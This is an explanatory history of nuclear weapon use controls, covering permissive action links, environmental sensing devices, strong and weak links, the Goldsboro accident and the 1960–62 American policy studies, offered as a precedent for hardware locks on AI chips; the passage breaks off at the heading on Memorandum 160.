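# Permissive action links and other use controls on nuclear weapons, as a precedent for hardware locks on AI chips

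## What nuclear use control is and what problem it answers

Use control means the devices and procedures that prevent deliberate but unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon by someone who has access to it. The best-known device is the permissive action link (PAL), which is built into or attached to the weapon and blocks arming until someone enters the right code. American engineers developed the first PALs around 1960, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The official American definition, in the Department of Energy's *Use Control*, requires the measures to allow "timely authorized use" of a nuclear explosive and to preclude or delay an unauthorized detonation.

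Some people who design limits on AI chips propose hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into a chip to report, verify or restrict how its holder uses it. One party would hold the chip while another kept some control over its use. Some nuclear weapons have worked this way for more than sixty years, which is why designers of chip limits study their use controls.

Five parties recur in the nuclear history. The owning state makes the weapon and its lock and controls the codes. In this history it is usually the United States, acting through its president. A commander leads the forces that would deliver the weapon. A custodian is the person or unit with physical charge of it, such as a civilian official or a soldier standing beside an aircraft. An ally is another state whose forces train to deliver the owning state's weapons. A thief is an outsider who takes one, whether a terrorist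 or an enemy unit that overruns a storage site. Fences and guards can keep a thief away from a weapon, but they are much less use against a commander, a custodian or an ally's pilot, whose jobs put them next to it.

### From the order to the detonation

The president first authorizes the use of a nuclear weapon, and the order travels down the chain of command with an authorization code that people use to verify it. This code does not unlock the weapon. If the weapon has a lock, the crew also needs an unlock code, which physically enables the weapon.

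The crew can then arm the weapon. Before release, a series of components interrupts the path between a bomb's electrical power source and the parts that set it off. Arming closes those gaps one after another. Fuzing determines when the weapon detonates. A timer, radar or impact sensor produces a signal at the intended time or height, or on contact. In the last step, firing, the firing system sends a burst of stored electrical energy to the detonators, which set off chemical high explosive. In an implosion weapon, the most common kind, that explosive squeezes a core of plutonium or enriched uranium until a chain reaction runs through it.

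Because the sequence is electrical, designers can control it by interrupting the power supply. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) reports that nuclear designers mostly did this, whereas makers of conventional bombs generally put a physical break between the initiator and the explosive. Stevens spent three decades at Sandia, the laboratory in New Mexico that designs the arming, fuzing and firing systems of American nuclear weapons. Interrupting the power lets designers set conditions for arming. A PAL requires a code, while other devices require the motion of a real delivery or a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate.

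### Safety, security and use control

Engineers at Sandia came to treat safety, security and use control as separate disciplines, and Stevens defined each by the probability of an unwanted event.

- Safety concerns the probability that a weapon produces a nuclear detonation spontaneously or through an accident. For sealed-pit weapons, the type that entered the stockpile in 1957, the accepted threshold became one in a million per exposure to a severe accident. Anything up to the equivalent of four pounds of TNT from the nuclear material fell within the limit.
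- Security concerns the probability of losing physical possession of a weapon, or of losing critical information about it, to someone who could endanger national defense.
- Use control concerns the probability that an adversary could produce a nuclear detonation, given that physical security has already failed.

Only the last of these starts from a failure. Stevens doubted that anyone could put a meaningful number on the risk, because it depends on the threat. Engineers can estimate how often bombers crash and burn, but not how skilled a thief will be or how often a pilot will decide to act alone.

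The wording also fits some of the five parties better than others. A thief has already breached security by the time use control matters, but a commander or an ally's pilot may never breach it, since the rules allow them to be where they are. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, the announcement of a documentary film on the subject, describes the PAL as a barrier against an unauthorized person who has obtained access. That description covers insiders if "unauthorized" refers to the act rather than to the person's permission to be there. This sense matters for most of the history. Stevens dated serious concern about use control to the late 1950s, when the United States began placing weapons with the forces of its NATO allies.

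A measure that serves one aim can be useless for another. A switch that stays open through a fire improves safety but doesn't stop a pilot who sends the correct arming signals. A fence keeps out thieves but doesn't reduce the risk from lightning.

### Always and never

American policymakers wanted nuclear weapons that would always work when called upon and would never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human error or malice. Weapons engineers call this "always/never". A device that helps meet one requirement usually makes the other harder to meet.

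Designers worked on the "always" half first. In the 1940s the United States had enough fissile material for only a few bombs, and according to Stevens the designers at Los Alamos aimed for fewer than one use in fifty thousand to fall short of full yield. They used spring-driven timers from household ovens and tail-warning radars from bombers. Many of those parts failed, so the designers duplicated them to let a bomb work even if one of a pair did not. By the early 1950s the supply of material had grown, and a joint committee relaxed the goal to one failure in a hundred.

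A lock makes a weapon less reliable, because it adds another part that has to work. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon works 99 times in 100 and that its new lock fails to open one time in 100 even with the right code. Assuming failures are independent, the weapon now works with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, so the lock has roughly doubled the failure rate. The designer could fit a second lock on a parallel path, so that the locks block authorized use only if both stick, a chance of one in 10,000. But an intruder would then have two locks to try and would need to defeat only one.

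Use controls can fail mechanically, and they can also delay a weapon's use, because the code has to reach the crew, perhaps in the middle of a nuclear attack, and entering it takes time. Stevens reproduced a chart from a Sandia briefing that lists fourteen considerations in deploying a nuclear weapon. It includes safety, security and control among the things to improve in peacetime, and reaction time and operational constraints among the things to reduce in war.

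Weapon readiness often took priority. In 1954 a Sandia engineer, Del Olson, found that development problems with a switch meant to keep a bomb safe threatened the delivery schedule. The vice president in charge of weapons development told him that a delay was unacceptable, which in effect meant accepting some loss of safety instead. Olson's team managed to fix the switch in time. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of American nuclear policy, saw the same priority on a larger scale. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) quotes his judgment that control of the most destructive American forces had for decades leaned "much more strongly toward always."

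### Control by keeping the parts apart

For the first decade, the United States needed no coded lock because it could store an essential part of the bomb separately. Early implosion weapons had a removable capsule of fissile material, without which they could not produce a nuclear explosion. In 1952 and 1953, Stevens was an Army officer in a battalion that took warheads from storage and prepared them for artillery units. The last steps were to insert the capsule and replace a green plug marked SAFE with a red one marked ARM. Aircrews often inserted the capsule only after takeoff.

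The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put those capsules in civilian hands by giving custody of atomic weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a board of five civilians. In *Guarding the guardians*, the political scientist Peter Feaver traces civilian "assertive control" of the weapons to this act. The president could direct transfers to the armed forces, and to use the bomb he would have ordered the commission to release capsules to them. Stevens described the resulting protection against accidents as absolute. It could fail only through a deliberate human act, and even then the military would first have had to get the capsule from its civilian custodian.

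Military leaders objected to civilian custody from the start, using an early form of the "always" argument. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) reproduces a 1948 memorandum drafted by General Kenneth Nichols, which warned that putting a function under "two masters" leaves "room for failure to act" through simple confusion. The services also argued that men who had never handled a weapon could not rely on it in battle. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, refused to yield, and in July 1948 President Truman sided with him, calling custody a proper function of the civil authorities.

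Custody in this dispute meant looking after weapons and did not include the right to use them. In May 1948, the military listed a custodian's duties as accounting for weapons, protecting, inspecting and repairing them, and making them available for training and study. The president decided whether to use them, whoever had custody. Civilian custody added a second organization whose cooperation was needed before anyone could use a weapon.

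That second organization's role shrank year by year. At one permanent storage site in 1950, eleven AEC employees worked among roughly 500 military personnel. That same year, during the Korean War, Truman let the military store bombs without their capsules in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. The plan was to fly the capsules out in an emergency. In 1951 he also approved the transfer of a small number of capsules, and the Air Force took complete weapons to Guam. At least one AEC commissioner already thought civilian custody "an empty concept." Eisenhower went further in 1953 and approved matching capsules for the bombs already aboard ships and at bases where the United States could decide alone.

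Separation caused military problems that grew as warning times shrank. A practice alert in June 1955 exposed potentially serious delays in the procedure for releasing weapons. The following year, defense officials told the commission that crews had to place the capsule in the insertion mechanism of the high-yield bombs of the day before loading the bomb. If they loaded the aircraft before the release order came, they had to unload it to add the capsule. If the aircraft left to escape an attack on its base, it carried an incomplete weapon and had to land somewhere before it could strike. Eisenhower approved automatic transfer of the AEC's finished weapons in defined emergencies, and military officers began to act as the commission's custodians aboard ships and aircraft.

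In early 1959 Eisenhower gave the Defense Department custody of the last dispersed weapons it did not already hold, those with yields above 600 kilotons. The stockpile had grown from about 13 weapons in April 1947 to more than 12,000. According to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, a summary of this history sent to the White House in 1961, less than 10 percent of the stockpile remained with the Atomic Energy Commission. Presidents had therefore chosen to give up most civilian custody of the weapons before anyone ordered a coded lock.

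### Sealed pits and forces on alert

A new design, the sealed-pit weapon, also removed the physical gap between capsule and bomb, because the manufacturer permanently enclosed the fissile core inside the high explosive. Designers liked it mainly because it used scarce fissile material more efficiently. The first sealed-pit warhead to enter regular production was the W25, built for an air-defense missile, in January 1957.

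Batteries changed at about the same time. Earlier weapons ran on wet cells that crews had to charge and install before a mission, and a charged battery lasted less than a month. The new thermal batteries stayed inert until an electrical pulse started them, so they could stay inside the weapon for years. Engineers called the resulting weapons "wooden bombs" because crews could store them with almost as little care as a piece of wood. But a weapon in storage now always contained every element needed for a detonation, with open switches interrupting the firing sequence.

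In January 1958, an Air Force safety group reviewed the warhead for the first American long-range missiles. It concluded that a person who knew the electrical circuits and had some equipment, a little time and the intent could detonate this warhead, or any other the group had investigated, at full yield. Physical security was the main obstacle. It might stop a thief, but it offered little protection against people the guards were supposed to let through.

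The military tried to keep some separation. By 1960, according to the Department of Defense history, American custodians supporting slower allied units, such as those with howitzers and short-range rockets, held back the arming plugs of sealed-pit weapons. They inserted the plug, which served the purpose the capsule once had, only after receiving and authenticating an order. For the Thor and Jupiter missiles, however, defense officials judged that removing a vital part would delay a launch too long and might make the system less safe, so they relied on an American officer's control of the launch.

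Aircraft on alert left even less time. NATO's supreme commander had authorized some allied squadrons to keep two aircraft each ready to go within fifteen minutes, and the rules allowed crews to store a few weapons on the aircraft. Burr recounts that members of Congress touring European bases in late 1960 found German fighter-bombers already carrying American nuclear weapons, with a young American soldier on guard.

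## Sensors and safety switches that prevent accidental arming

Sealed-pit weapons were complete even in storage, so engineers at Sandia used motion to distinguish a weapon on its way to a target from a stored one. An environmental sensing device (ESD) is a switch in the arming circuit that stays open until it senses the conditions of a real delivery, such as the acceleration of a launch.

### Switches that close on launch

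In a missile warhead, the switch sits between the incoming arming signals and the firing set, the unit that stores and releases energy for the detonators. The switch is open while the warhead is in a bunker, on a truck or hanging from a hoist, so a mistaken arming signal does not reach the firing set. At launch, the rocket motor pushes the warhead for much longer than a bump or a drop would. In the most widely used early device, this push moved a piston through a small cylinder. Air leaking past the piston slowed it, so a launch could move it far enough to close the contacts but a brief knock could not. Arming signals that arrived after the contacts closed could reach the firing set.

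American warheads still use the principle. Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks* describes a launch accelerometer in the W76-1, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The accelerometer closes several circuits while the missile is boosting, but leaves them open if the missile does not perform as required. The missile sends the signal that powers up the rest of the system only after these circuits close.

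Stevens helped put the first of these switches into a missile warhead. In January 1958 he was the project engineer for the XW-49, which Sandia was developing for the first long-range missiles. His supervisor, Bob Peurifoy, had removed even an ordinary arm/safe switch from the design, reasoning that the warhead was inert without two separate arming signals, which the missile would supply only in flight. Stevens presented this argument to the Air Force safety group, which concluded instead that physical security was the main barrier to sabotage. Peurifoy did not want to rely on guards, so he had Stevens obtain a prototype inertial switch that Sandia was developing for a bomb and install a pair in the warhead, where they interrupted one of the arming lines. Sandia planned to supply the Air Force with modification kits by August 1959.

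The switches guarded against mistakes more than sabotage. Stevens said the retrofit was meant to guard against an unintentional act by "friendly troops" before they installed the warhead in a missile. John Foster, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, had seen a technician at a military site probing a warhead's connector with a test meter, apparently without authorization. The new switches would make a mistake like that less dangerous. They would also hinder a saboteur, though much less than a lock would.

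The Army objected to Sandia's original plan, in which the switches would close on the deceleration of re-entry, late in the flight. The Army's Picatinny Arsenal designed the adaption kit, the equipment that connected the warhead to the missile, and this kit also relied on motion sensing. Captain Samuel Skemp, an Army project officer for the Jupiter missile, argued that Sandia's switches might interfere with the kit at a critical moment, and he doubted that they would add much safety. The missile program was too rushed for a long dispute, so the Sandia team redesigned the switches to respond to launch instead. This resolved the concern about interference but gave up any protection the switches might have given during the flight. The team also dropped the name "trajectory sensing device", which sounded too much like a device for arming. According to Stevens, the Army never accepted the need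 for ESDs, and they went ahead because the Air Force safety group endorsed them.

In 1959 Sandia began fitting such devices to all warheads bound for Europe. Managers chose a single small switch, the MC-1107, for most of the stockpile. This saved money but risked manufacturing problems, because the supplier had to keep the piston's diameter accurate to within 20 millionths of an inch. Willis Whitfield, a Sandia engineer, invented the clean room during this work.

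Some people at Sandia called the switches "goofproofers" because they protected against handlers' errors. The name did not help the switches gain acceptance. Stevens heard that Air Force officers had bluntly told a Sandia manager that their service had no "goof-off" personnel. Sandia's project leaders also resented having to add the part, and some found it awkward to explain to military contacts why a finished design needed a safety correction.

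An environmental sensing device (ESD) responds to physical circumstances, as a location check on an AI chip would, and cannot identify who gave the order. An unauthorized launch produces the same acceleration as an authorized one, so the switch closes in both cases. The device is useful against a thief who takes only the warhead, but gives little protection against one who also takes the missile, or against a crew that already has both.

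Some weapons also have no distinctive motion to sense. Soldiers would have carried demolition charges into place and left them there, so Sandia developed a switch for them that closed on a series of pulses from outside the weapon. The coded lock grew out of that switch. Gravity bombs were difficult for another reason. Plummer and Greenwood point out in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (1998) that accidents often mimic a weapon's normal delivery. A bomb that falls out of an aircraft by accident moves in much the same way as one that the crew drops on purpose.

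### The Goldsboro accident

On January 24, 1961, the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed, and the bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about four megatons. One landed almost intact under its parachute, while the other fell free and broke apart when it hit the ground.

The bomb with the parachute went through nearly its whole arming sequence. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a 1987 review by Richard Brodie of Sandia that gives the order of events:

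1. The bomb bay twisted as the aircraft broke up and pulled out a safing pin. Only the crew was supposed to remove this pin, with a lanyard from the cockpit.
2. As the bomb dropped away, it pulled a cable free, and its internal generator supplied power.
3. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened and a timer ran.
4. The bomb's batteries started.
5. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

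The arm/safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still at "safe", and it prevented the detonation.

Accounts differ over how many safeguards failed. Parker Jones, a Sandia safety official who reviewed the accident in 1969, counted three out of four, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). In a Sandia film that Wellerstein transcribes, engineers say instead that all but one switch "operated". That wording is more accurate, because the pressure switches and the timer worked as they should when a bomb falls. Only the pin and the arm/safe switch depended on a decision by the crew, and the crash overrode the pin. Jones's count is still a fair measure of how much protection remained, because nothing else would have stopped the bomb if the arm/safe switch had failed. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that publishes declassified records, posted two fuller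 Sandia reports from February 1961, and both attribute the outcome to the arm/safe switch. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, later spoke of "the failure of two wires to cross", which makes the escape sound more accidental than it was.

The other bomb was further from detonating, partly by luck. Its parachute never opened, so its timer did not start the high-voltage battery. But the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that the impact turned this bomb's arm/safe switch to the armed position. The impact also broke the switch's contacts, so it could not pass current. Brodie wrote that the bomb's high explosive detonated when it hit the ground. However, *Accident Report of B52G Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base North Carolina* (1961), which Sandia wrote after a week in the area, records no detonation of either weapon. This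 report is better evidence than Brodie's review because it drew on a visit to the area just after the accident, 26 years before he wrote.

The type of switch that kept the bomb from arming at Goldsboro sometimes failed. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) counts 25 that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981 because of equipment malfunction or human error, and the Sandia film mentions more than 30 incidents. Before the crash, Sandia had designed a modification that would have improved the bomb's response to such an accident, and Stevens recalled that kits were already on their way to the Air Force. Bombs of this type then stayed in storage until crews had modified them.

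### The 1968 standards

Early designers relied on ordinary parts to fail safely. They assumed, for example, that solder would melt in a fire and open a circuit, or that a short circuit would disable the weapon. Plummer and Greenwood call some of these assumptions grossly misleading, since a short circuit can cause further damage with unpredictable results. In 1964 a bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana and caught fire. The designers had not anticipated that combination of cold and heat. Crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 scattered radioactive material over wide areas.

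Two months after Thule, Carl Walske set numerical limits for new weapons. He chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which represented the Defense Department in its dealings with the Atomic Energy Commission. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reproduces the text. The probability of a premature nuclear detonation was not to exceed:

- one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and operation
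- one in a million for each accident or other exposure to abnormal conditions

Both limits apply only until the weapon receives its prearm signal, which at the time meant the acceleration of launch. For a large stockpile, the two limits allow similar annual risks. If 10,000 weapons each last ten years, a lifetime risk of one in a billion per weapon comes to about one in a million per year across the stockpile. The limit for accidents gives the same annual figure if one weapon has an accident each year.

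The accident record cannot show whether weapons meet such a standard. American nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, and none produced even a partial nuclear detonation. But with only 32 accidents, the risk could still have been as high as 9 percent per accident, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Some of those weapons also had no nuclear capsule in place. Donnell also rules out proving safety by destructive testing, because it would cost too much and no number of tests could cover every possible accident, so the evidence had to come mainly from the design.

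### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

From the late 1960s, Sandia's engineers developed an approach called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. They put the parts essential to a detonation inside a small protected region and designed that region to fail safely, so they no longer had to predict how a whole weapon would behave in every accident. The method combines isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

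Isolation means surrounding those parts with a barrier that keeps out electrical and other energy. A complete barrier would also prevent intended use, so designers leave a path through it and interrupt that path with a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that stays open in an accident. Most designs put two strong links in series. In the arrangement that Donnell illustrates, one responds to a signal of human intent and the other to a signal that the weapon is on a proper trajectory. The intent signal was missing at Goldsboro, where falling was enough to operate most of the switches.

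Incompatibility means the signal that opens the way through a strong link must be unlike anything an accident would produce. Each strong link responds to a unique signal rather than to ordinary current, which damaged wiring can easily deliver to a switch. The signal is typically a pattern of 24 events, each of which can take one of two forms. There are 2²⁴ such patterns, so if an accident produced 24 events at random, they would match the right one about once in 16.8 million attempts.

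The electrical signals in real accidents are not purely random. A loose wire might produce a steady current or regular pulses, so designers choose patterns without simple repetition or symmetry. They also avoid storing the complete pattern along the route to the strong link, where a single fault might release it all at once. Most strong links allow only one attempt and lock after a wrong event, which prevents a long burst of electrical noise from eventually matching the right sequence.

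The pattern of a unique signal need not be secret because it guards against accidents such as fires and lightning strikes. A person who learned the pattern could reproduce it, so a unique signal cannot replace an unlock code, even though both are sequences that close a switch.

No barrier survives every accident, so inoperability is meant to disable the weapon before the barrier fails. A weak link is a part the weapon needs to detonate that fails early under stress. The usual example is the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators. In Donnell's illustration of a fire, the capacitor fails permanently at about 300°F, while the strong link keeps working until about 1,100°F. By the time the fire opens a path for stray energy, the weapon can no longer use that energy to detonate. Wolfgang calls this a "thermal race" and compares it to a fire that melts an ice cream bar before it melts a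 steel lock.

The capacitor can be relied on to fail before the strong links only if they heat up together. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that in the first generation of these designs, from the 1970s, the capacitor was not always close to the strong links. A local hot spot could have damaged a strong link before the capacitor failed.

### Multiplying the barriers

One in a million is a difficult standard for a single switch. To demonstrate it by testing, Wolfgang explains, engineers would need tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than they would ever build for the weapons themselves. A failure rate of one in a thousand is much easier to achieve and check. Designers therefore use two strong links in series, so that stray energy has to pass both. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an accident and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is:

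1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

In normal conditions, a third switch with the same failure rate lowers the probability to one in a billion. Designers do not count on that switch in an accident. In Wolfgang's example, a downed power line destroys it, and the two strong links still keep the probability at one in a million.

The calculation assumes that the two links fail independently. Suppose one in twenty of the first link's failures has a cause that also defeats the second. The chance of losing both is then at least 1/1,000 × 1/20, or 1 in 20,000, which is fifty times what the standard allows. Making each link a little stronger would not help much, because the shared cause accounts for nearly all the remaining risk.

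At Goldsboro, a shared cause defeated several safety devices. An engineer who assumed that the safing pin, the pressure switches, the timer and the arm/safe switch each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, and multiplied, would have put the chance of all four failing at one in a trillion. But the breakup of the aircraft pulled the pin and dropped the bomb, and the fall operated the pressure switches and started the timer. Only the arm/safe switch remained, so the real probability was the chance that this one switch would fail.

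To avoid this, designers use strong links that work in different ways and respond to different patterns. In the W76-1, one strong link is electrical and the other is magnetic. Ideally each would also have its own kind of weak link, but Plummer and Greenwood concede that lack of space often prevents this.

The new methods spread slowly because older weapons had no room for the extra parts. In 1974, Sandia warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be retrofitted or retired. Its staff showed officials a board of components that they had burned and crushed, and according to the National Security Archive, some of the officials reacted angrily. The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979. In 1998, the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no strong links with unique signals. In 2012, Wolfgang wrote that all modern American weapon systems followed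 the three principles.

### Why safety stayed separate from use control

A strong link and a coded lock both hold open a switch on the way to a detonation, and combining them would save space and parts. Stevens reports that Sandia refused to combine them, starting with the earliest discussions of coded locks. It used separate hardware for safety and use control and assigned the two to different research and development organizations.

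Use-control locks and safety switches were kept separate mainly because they need to operate at different times. A use-control lock should open as soon as practical after proper authorization arrives, because the crew may have little time to act. A safety switch should close as late as practical, ideally after the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target. On an alert aircraft, the interval between those two moments includes the taxi, the takeoff and most of the flight, when a crash is a real possibility. If a single switch did both jobs and closed when the code arrived, the bomb would spend that interval without its protection against accidents. If it closed only near the target, the crew would fly the whole mission without knowing whether the bomb would unlock.

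The Air Force did not always keep the safety switch open as long as it could. The B61-5 bomb, which reached production in late 1977, was the first weapon with the enhanced safety hardware, but one of the aircraft assigned to carry it for NATO, the aging F-4 fighter-bomber, had no equipment for sending the unique signal in flight. The Air Force had therefore required Sandia to provide a way for ground crews to bypass one of the bomb's two main safety devices. Under the Air Force's proposed rules, crews would set this bypass when they loaded the bomb and leave it set throughout ground alert so that the aircraft could take off quickly.

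In a letter of December 23, 1977, Sandia objected that the bypass would remove the device that protected the bomb from stray voltages in the aircraft, and said it saw no clear operational need for the bypass during the alert. F-4s had experienced at least five such electrical faults in the previous four years, and one of them had operated a safety component in a bomb. In the idealized calculation, removing one of the two barriers raises the risk in an accident from one in a million to one in a thousand. The coded lock could keep the crew from using the bomb without authorization, but it did not replace the missing barrier against electrical faults.

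Stevens proposed that the crew send the unique signal from the ground when they entered the unlock code, which he understood to be about as late as they could manage. The Air Force preferred the bypass at loading. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work, was no more receptive. Its military applications office told Sandia to stop replying to it directly and to send comments through the department's Albuquerque office, which had already approved interim rules. Jack Howard, Sandia's executive vice president, protested that safety rules might end up without civilian signatures. His draft called this "unfortunate if not illegal" until Stevens suggested the milder "contrary to statutory intent".

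At Stevens's suggestion, the department sent a review team to an air base in West Germany, and the team recommended approving the Air Force's rules. Leon Smith, Sandia's member of the team, disagreed in writing. He argued that the crew could meet the required reaction time without setting the bypass at loading, and that it would be better to set it at the last opportunity before takeoff. Sandia did not take the matter any higher. The F-4 was about to leave the nuclear mission, and Stevens was certain that this influenced the decision.

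## Why the United States ordered coded locks in 1962

Safety switches do not stop a crew that can send the correct signals. In late 1960, members of Congress who visited NATO bases found little else to stop allied crews from using American nuclear weapons. Eighteen months later, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for all American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO commands, including those that American forces would deliver.

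### The 1960 inspection

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the nuclear program for both houses of Congress. In November and December 1960, several of its members toured NATO bases with their scientific adviser, Harold Agnew, who headed the weapons division at Los Alamos. They saw allied fighter-bombers on alert with American bombs aboard.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described one such site to the former secretary of state Dean Acheson in February 1961. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records the details. Two F-84F fighter-bombers could take off within five minutes. Four guards stood outside a fence around the aircraft, and one American serviceman inside it had custody of both bombs. An American officer sat by a telephone in the pilots' ready room. Wiesner said the allied force could clearly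 take off with the bombs if it wanted to. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon official at the briefing, questioned systems that relied on two keys, one of them American. A congressman had found the American key hanging on a control-room wall.

In an often-repeated story from the tour, someone asked a young American sentry how he would stop a pilot who decided to take off without orders. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

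At a closed session in September 1962, Chet Holifield, the committee's chairman, explained what had worried its members, according to a transcript posted by the National Security Archive. He called the American role "token custody". He saw a risk of sabotage, or of a "Colonel's Revolt" in which officers seized the weapons, in a country with an unstable government or strong communist infiltration. He also recalled a base that depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, in Paris.

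The committee also had a legal complaint. The Atomic Energy Act required the United States to keep possession of its weapons, but Holifield pointed out that it never used or defined the word "custody", on which the arrangements in Europe rested. He said that most of Congress wrongly believed the military was following the law. Wiesner largely agreed, telling Acheson that the American military had been operating illegally and that the administration should not dismiss Holifield as an obstructor. Documents at the National Security Archive show that Kennedy also wondered whether the arrangements "actually conformed to law".

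Earlier in 1960, Leon Smith and Don Cotter of Sandia had briefed Agnew on a pulse-operated switch that their colleague Don Wilkes had invented for demolition charges. Stevens credits Agnew with connecting this switch to the committee's concern. If the pulses could come only from a higher authority, the pilot and the sentry could not arm the bomb by themselves. On January 5, 1961, a few weeks after the tour, the heads of Los Alamos and Sandia sent the Atomic Energy Commission a memorandum by Agnew arguing for such a device. The switch existed before anyone in the government had formally asked for a lock. Stevens thought this was typical of Sandia, which liked to demonstrate hardware well before the military stated a requirement.

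### The studies of 1961 and 1962

The new administration stopped sending additional warheads for allied forces while it studied how to control them. About 500 were already in Europe. Three high-level groups then examined whether hardware should help control them.

Stern, an assistant director of defense research and engineering, led the first group in the spring of 1961. He had just spent six months studying the control of strategic forces in the United States, and had found that a few enemy weapons could destroy the headquarters that would give the order to attack. Military officers told him not to worry, because aircraft commanders would know what to do "as loyal Americans". Stern thought this dangerous. He estimated that Lincoln Air Force Base in Nebraska was only about 40 miles from the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command. An aircraft commander at Lincoln might see the mushroom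 cloud from a nuclear accident near the headquarters and conclude that a war had begun.

In a memorandum of March 22, 1961, Stern proposed an "interlock" that would prevent a weapon from being triggered until someone used the key. The State Department called the proposal constructive in a July 1961 analysis. Stern thought a mechanical interlock could prevent some unauthorized use but would not stop commanders in the field from using a weapon too early, while an electronic one could. Someone, possibly even the president, might also be able to operate the electronic version remotely, according to The President and the Bomb's *Atomic Stockpiles Memorandum* (2018), an online archive's summary of the analysis. But Stern thought this version was years away.

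John Pender, a State Department lawyer, was only partly persuaded, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), a reprint of notes by the National Security Archive. He thought a lock might not settle the dispute with Congress over custody, because it could not keep anyone from seizing a weapon, but it would remove the main motive for seizing one. Pender found a competing paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff more troubling. The chiefs were satisfied with the existing arrangements and saw no need for Stern's change or any other. The tone of their paper gave Pender the impression that units in the field would use their weapons when they saw fit, without waiting for the president.

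The Berlin crisis made the matter more urgent. On August 31, 1961, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, Kennedy asked for quick measures to strengthen control over the weapons in Europe. A group under Earle Partridge, a retired Air Force general, took on the task. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, summarized its preliminary findings in *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum of October 31. Partridge considered the safeguards against accidents and seizure adequate for weapons that American forces would use, but wanted stronger custody of those intended for allies. He urged the government to speed up work on the "permissive link", a combination lock that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had by then ordered developed. Custodians would receive the combination only when firing was authorized.

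Partridge's group also warned that headquarters and communications in Europe were so vulnerable that an enemy might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorize their use, a problem that locks could make worse.

The Special Weapon Arming Committee, under the Defense Atomic Support Agency, carried out the last of the three studies in the winter of 1961–62. Stevens reports, without saying which, that some of the studies recommended no hardware because their members believed security measures were enough. Stern and Partridge both supported some kind of lock, so his remark fits the Arming Committee better. A recommendation against hardware also matches the view of the Joint Chiefs.

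### Wiesner's memorandum

In the spring of 1962, Kennedy asked Wiesner to review the cost and the technical options. Wiesner replied on May 29 with a memorandum that the White House later attached to the president's order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He began by asking what a lock was for, and listed four possible objectives, each technically harder than the one before:

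1. stopping a single "psychotic" individual
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
3. preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat
4. making weapons unusable if an organized group or a foreign power seized them by force

Wiesner thought that existing procedures already gave some protection against a lone individual, and that the available locks would make this protection "probably decisive". He expected the locks to deter unauthorized use by military units. He did not review the legal question. He acknowledged that the locks were not good enough against seizure by force. Full protection would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass its lock, and nobody had developed one.

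The locks gave the least protection against the danger that had started the discussion. Holifield's committee had worried about a coup or a hostile force taking the weapons, and people who seized a weapon might have time to work on its lock, while a pilot acting on impulse would not.

The Atomic Energy Commission proposed different equipment for different weapons. Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset numerical code. Some bombs could not easily take this lock, so crews would fit a mechanical combination lock over the arming-plug socket until something better was ready. Custodians would keep the arming plugs for these bombs, short-range missiles and eight-inch artillery shells in safes that could destroy their contents. The commission proposed nothing for the Davy Crockett, a small weapon that infantry might carry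 close to the front.

Wiesner gave the president five options. The commission had estimated the cost and completion date of each as a crash program.

| Option | Weapons covered | Total cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missile warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft normally on alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
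| III | All weapons for allied forces | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| IV | Option III plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| V | Option IV plus American systems in Britain and attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

Putting locks on every weapon meant for an ally would cost $10.2 million. The broadest option would also put locks on weapons that only Americans would deliver, for another $13.2 million, more than half of its total cost. Wiesner called the sums relatively small and told Kennedy that he could decide on policy grounds alone.

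### What Memorandum 160 ordered

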